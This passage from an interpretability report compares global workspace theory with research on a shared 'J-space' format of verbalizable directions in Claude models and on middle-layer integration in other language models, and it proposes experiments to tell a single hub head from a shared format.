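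### Global workspace theory

The idea that specialists share results through a common place is more developed in neuroscience. In 1988, Bernard Baars proposed that the brain contains many specialised processors, such as those for vision, language and movement, which mostly work independently. When a piece of information enters a global workspace, all of them can use it, which lets them work together on unfamiliar tasks. According to the theory, being conscious of something in the functional sense means that it has entered the workspace and is available for report and reasoning.

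Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe the neuronal version of global workspace theory, which they developed with Jean-Pierre Changeux. In this version, the workspace consists of neurons whose connections reach across the brain and which are especially common in areas such as the prefrontal cortex. These neurons amplify one representation, keep it active and share it. Two features help researchers recognise this process: entry into the workspace is sudden and all-or-none, which they call ignition, and capacity is small, so attending to one thing can keep another out.

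Like this neuronal version, a hub head is an identifiable component with unusually wide connections. But the theory's functional claim is broader, since information could be made widely available either by one component that distributes it or by many components that write and read a common format.

### A common format in Claude models

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for such a format in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They started with concepts that a model could put into words, even if it doesn't say them.

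To find these, they measured how a small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer, at the same position and later ones. They averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x^{\mathrm{final}}_{t'}}{\partial x^{\ell}_{t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Combining $J_\ell$ with the matrix that turns the final vector into token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Adding to the stream along the "spider" direction, for instance, makes the model more likely on average to say "spider" now or later. J-space is the researchers' term for everything that a few of these directions, usually up to 25, can form together. It never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the stream, so most of what the model represents lies outside it.

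Researchers tested whether the model uses this format for intermediate results. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude must identify the animal as a spider. The "spider" direction became active in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the activity along the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest of the residual stream unchanged, the top prediction changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step prompts, such swaps made the expected new answer the top prediction 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

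Swapping the animal took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. If the "spider" direction already contained the number 8, both swaps should work at the same depth. The gap is good evidence that the model used the intermediate concept before it computed the answer.

The researchers also represented each intermediate concept by averaging activity over prompts that implied it. The J-space made up about 10% to 15% of the variance in these representations. Swapping only that part changed the answer as expected in 61% of 90 prompts, while swapping everything else did so in 28%. When the researchers kept the second swap from changing the relevant J-space activity in later layers, the 28% fell to 6%. So most of the representations' effect on the answer went through the J-space, despite its small share of the variance.

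If later components share a format, an intermediate result in that format should be usable in many different second steps. Replacing "France" with "China" in the J-space changed Claude's answers about the capital, language and continent to match China. But across 16 operations on countries, months, animals and numbers, the same kind of swap gave the expected answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the directions for number words may not match how the model represents numbers.

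When the researchers removed the ten most active J-space directions at each position across a wide band of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while performance on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions barely changed. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working. Writing an intermediate result into the text lets the model read it back as input, so it doesn't have to complete every step in one pass through its layers.

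### A shared format is not a hub head

The J-space is a set of directions, not a component like a hub head. Many heads and feed-forward parts can write "Brazil" in the same directions, and many others can read it there, without any one of them connecting all the rest. Dehaene and Naccache similarly note that the J-space has no dedicated population of units, unlike the workspace neurons their theory predicts in the brain, and that the units carrying its contents also carry information outside it. The J-space isn't an ordinary linear subspace either, because its directions together can span the whole residual stream.

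Components could develop a common format without a hub to translate between them. Every part of the model trains on the same next-token error, and the final layer reads the token scores from fixed directions, so components in the middle layers may all benefit from writing in directions that later layers can easily turn into words. Nobody has shown that the J-space forms this way.

Gurnee and colleagues did find attention heads with a special role. For each head in the middle layers, they measured how strongly its output-value matrix passes on J-space directions and whether each direction comes out closer to itself than to the others. They called the top 1% "broadcast heads" because these heads carry information to other token positions. Elsewhere in this report, "broadcasting head" means a head whose output is read by many later heads.

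Removing these heads disrupted the J-space more than removing random heads from the same layers. At the most affected layers, 67% of the 25 strongest concepts at each position remained in the top 25, compared with 86% in the control. The most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% in the control. In another test, the researchers added a concept to the J-space while the model read a prompt, then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Removing the heads reduced the rate of reporting the right concept from 0.54 to 0.09, while removing random heads did not reduce it.

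These heads matter for carrying shared information between positions, but they are weak evidence for a translating hub. The researchers chose them partly because they preserve J-space directions, whereas a translating hub would take in several formats and write out one. The selection criteria also didn't include which earlier heads feed them, so the selection can't establish whether they receive input from many specialists.

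A shared format could also make some heads look like hubs. Heads that write in J-space directions will overlap with heads that read those directions, even if they never exchange information on real text. A head that does both could then seem well connected on both sides. The same confusion arises with the routing tables, where many heads can use channel 0 without depending on head 0.

The comparison with the brain is incomplete in other ways. Gurnee and colleagues say that Claude has no clearly separate input processors and that information spreads through successive layers rather than recurrent loops. They found something like ignition when they mixed the embeddings of two countries. Early layers reflected the proportions of the mixture, but from a little over a third of the way through the model, activity switched sharply to one country or the other. The capacity limit is also hard to compare.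 About 25 directions were typically active at once, but many represented related words. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present in the J-space at any position, and only one or two in any single layer.

### Which layers matter in multi-step reasoning

The Claude study tracks intermediate results, but it doesn't show which heads produce them. Zhang and colleagues looked more directly at where models combine information while solving math problems. Their synergy scores were highest in the middle layers, but they came from only ten questions in GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

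They also tested how much later layers depend on earlier ones. For an earlier layer $s$ and a later layer $l$, they subtracted what layer $s$ had written from the input to layer $l$ and recalculated only layer $l$. With $\Delta_l$ for what layer $l$ normally adds to the stream and $\bar\Delta_l$ for what it adds after the subtraction, the disturbance is

$$D(s,l) = \frac{\lVert \Delta_l - \bar\Delta_l \rVert_2}{\lVert \Delta_l \rVert_2}$$

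Contributions from middle layers caused the largest disturbances, even when the researchers subtracted them only at tokens the model had generated. This is better evidence of direct influence than the synergy scores, because layers between the contributing layer and the affected layer could not respond. But the subtraction removed everything a layer had written, including its feed-forward output, and the measure doesn't adjust for the size of each contribution. Middle layers could therefore have a wide influence without containing a hub head.

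In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the middle layers use a format that doesn't depend on particular words. "Cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", for example, share the pattern ABBA but no words. They trained a classifier to recognise such patterns from a layer's output on one set of words, then tested it on another set. The classifier worked best on the middle layers, where the individual words were also harder to identify.

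Something like this must be true if the hub account is right, since later heads have to recognise the same relationship whichever specialist or word it came from. The researchers saw similar trends in five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. However, many heads and feed-forward parts working together could produce the same result. The classifier shows that the information is accessible, but not that the model uses it to solve problems.

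### Predictions that separate the accounts

The J-space is an example of distributed integration in which many components share a format, while the S-inhibition heads are an example in which separate heads serve separate tasks. A model could combine these two forms, and a hub could exist alongside either, but the pure forms predict different results.

| Test | One main hub head | Shared format, no hub | Task-specific integrating heads |
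|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the best candidate head and prevent backups from taking over | Second steps fail in many unrelated tasks | Little damage in most tasks | Second steps fail in one task or a few related ones |
| Reach "Brazil" by different first steps | Formats differ before the hub's layer and match after it | Formats match as soon as the specialists write | Formats can differ between tasks throughout |
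| Test when later heads can use "Brazil" | Only after the hub's layer | Immediately after the specialist's layer | After the integrating head for that task |
| Make the model hold several unrelated results at one position | They interfere inside the hub | They interfere in the shared directions | They interfere mainly when tasks use the same heads |
| Train on some pairs of steps and test on new pairs | New pairs work if both steps use the hub | New pairs work if both steps use the format | New pairs often fail |

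The first three rows could distinguish a hub from a shared format, but the last cannot, because either could support generalisation. Researchers would have to look for the matching format in the whole residual stream, not just in the candidate head's output, since other components might produce it independently.

A rescue experiment would test this more directly. Researchers could remove a suspected hub while the model answers the question about Pelé, and check that the model still identifies Brazil but no longer reaches Brasília. They would then add back the head's output from a different question that also involves Brazil, such as one about the country where samba originated. If this restored the answer, and the method worked for many countries and for languages and currencies as well as capitals, the head would be supplying a reusable intermediate result.

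Adding any strong "Brazil" signal might produce "Brasília", so the experiment needs two controls. The first adds the same signal without removing the head, to measure how much the signal alone raises the score for "Brasília". The second removes a different head from the same layer and adds back that head's output from the samba question. The case for a hub would be strong only if removing the candidate head caused much more damage than removing the other head, and adding back the candidate's output repaired that damage.
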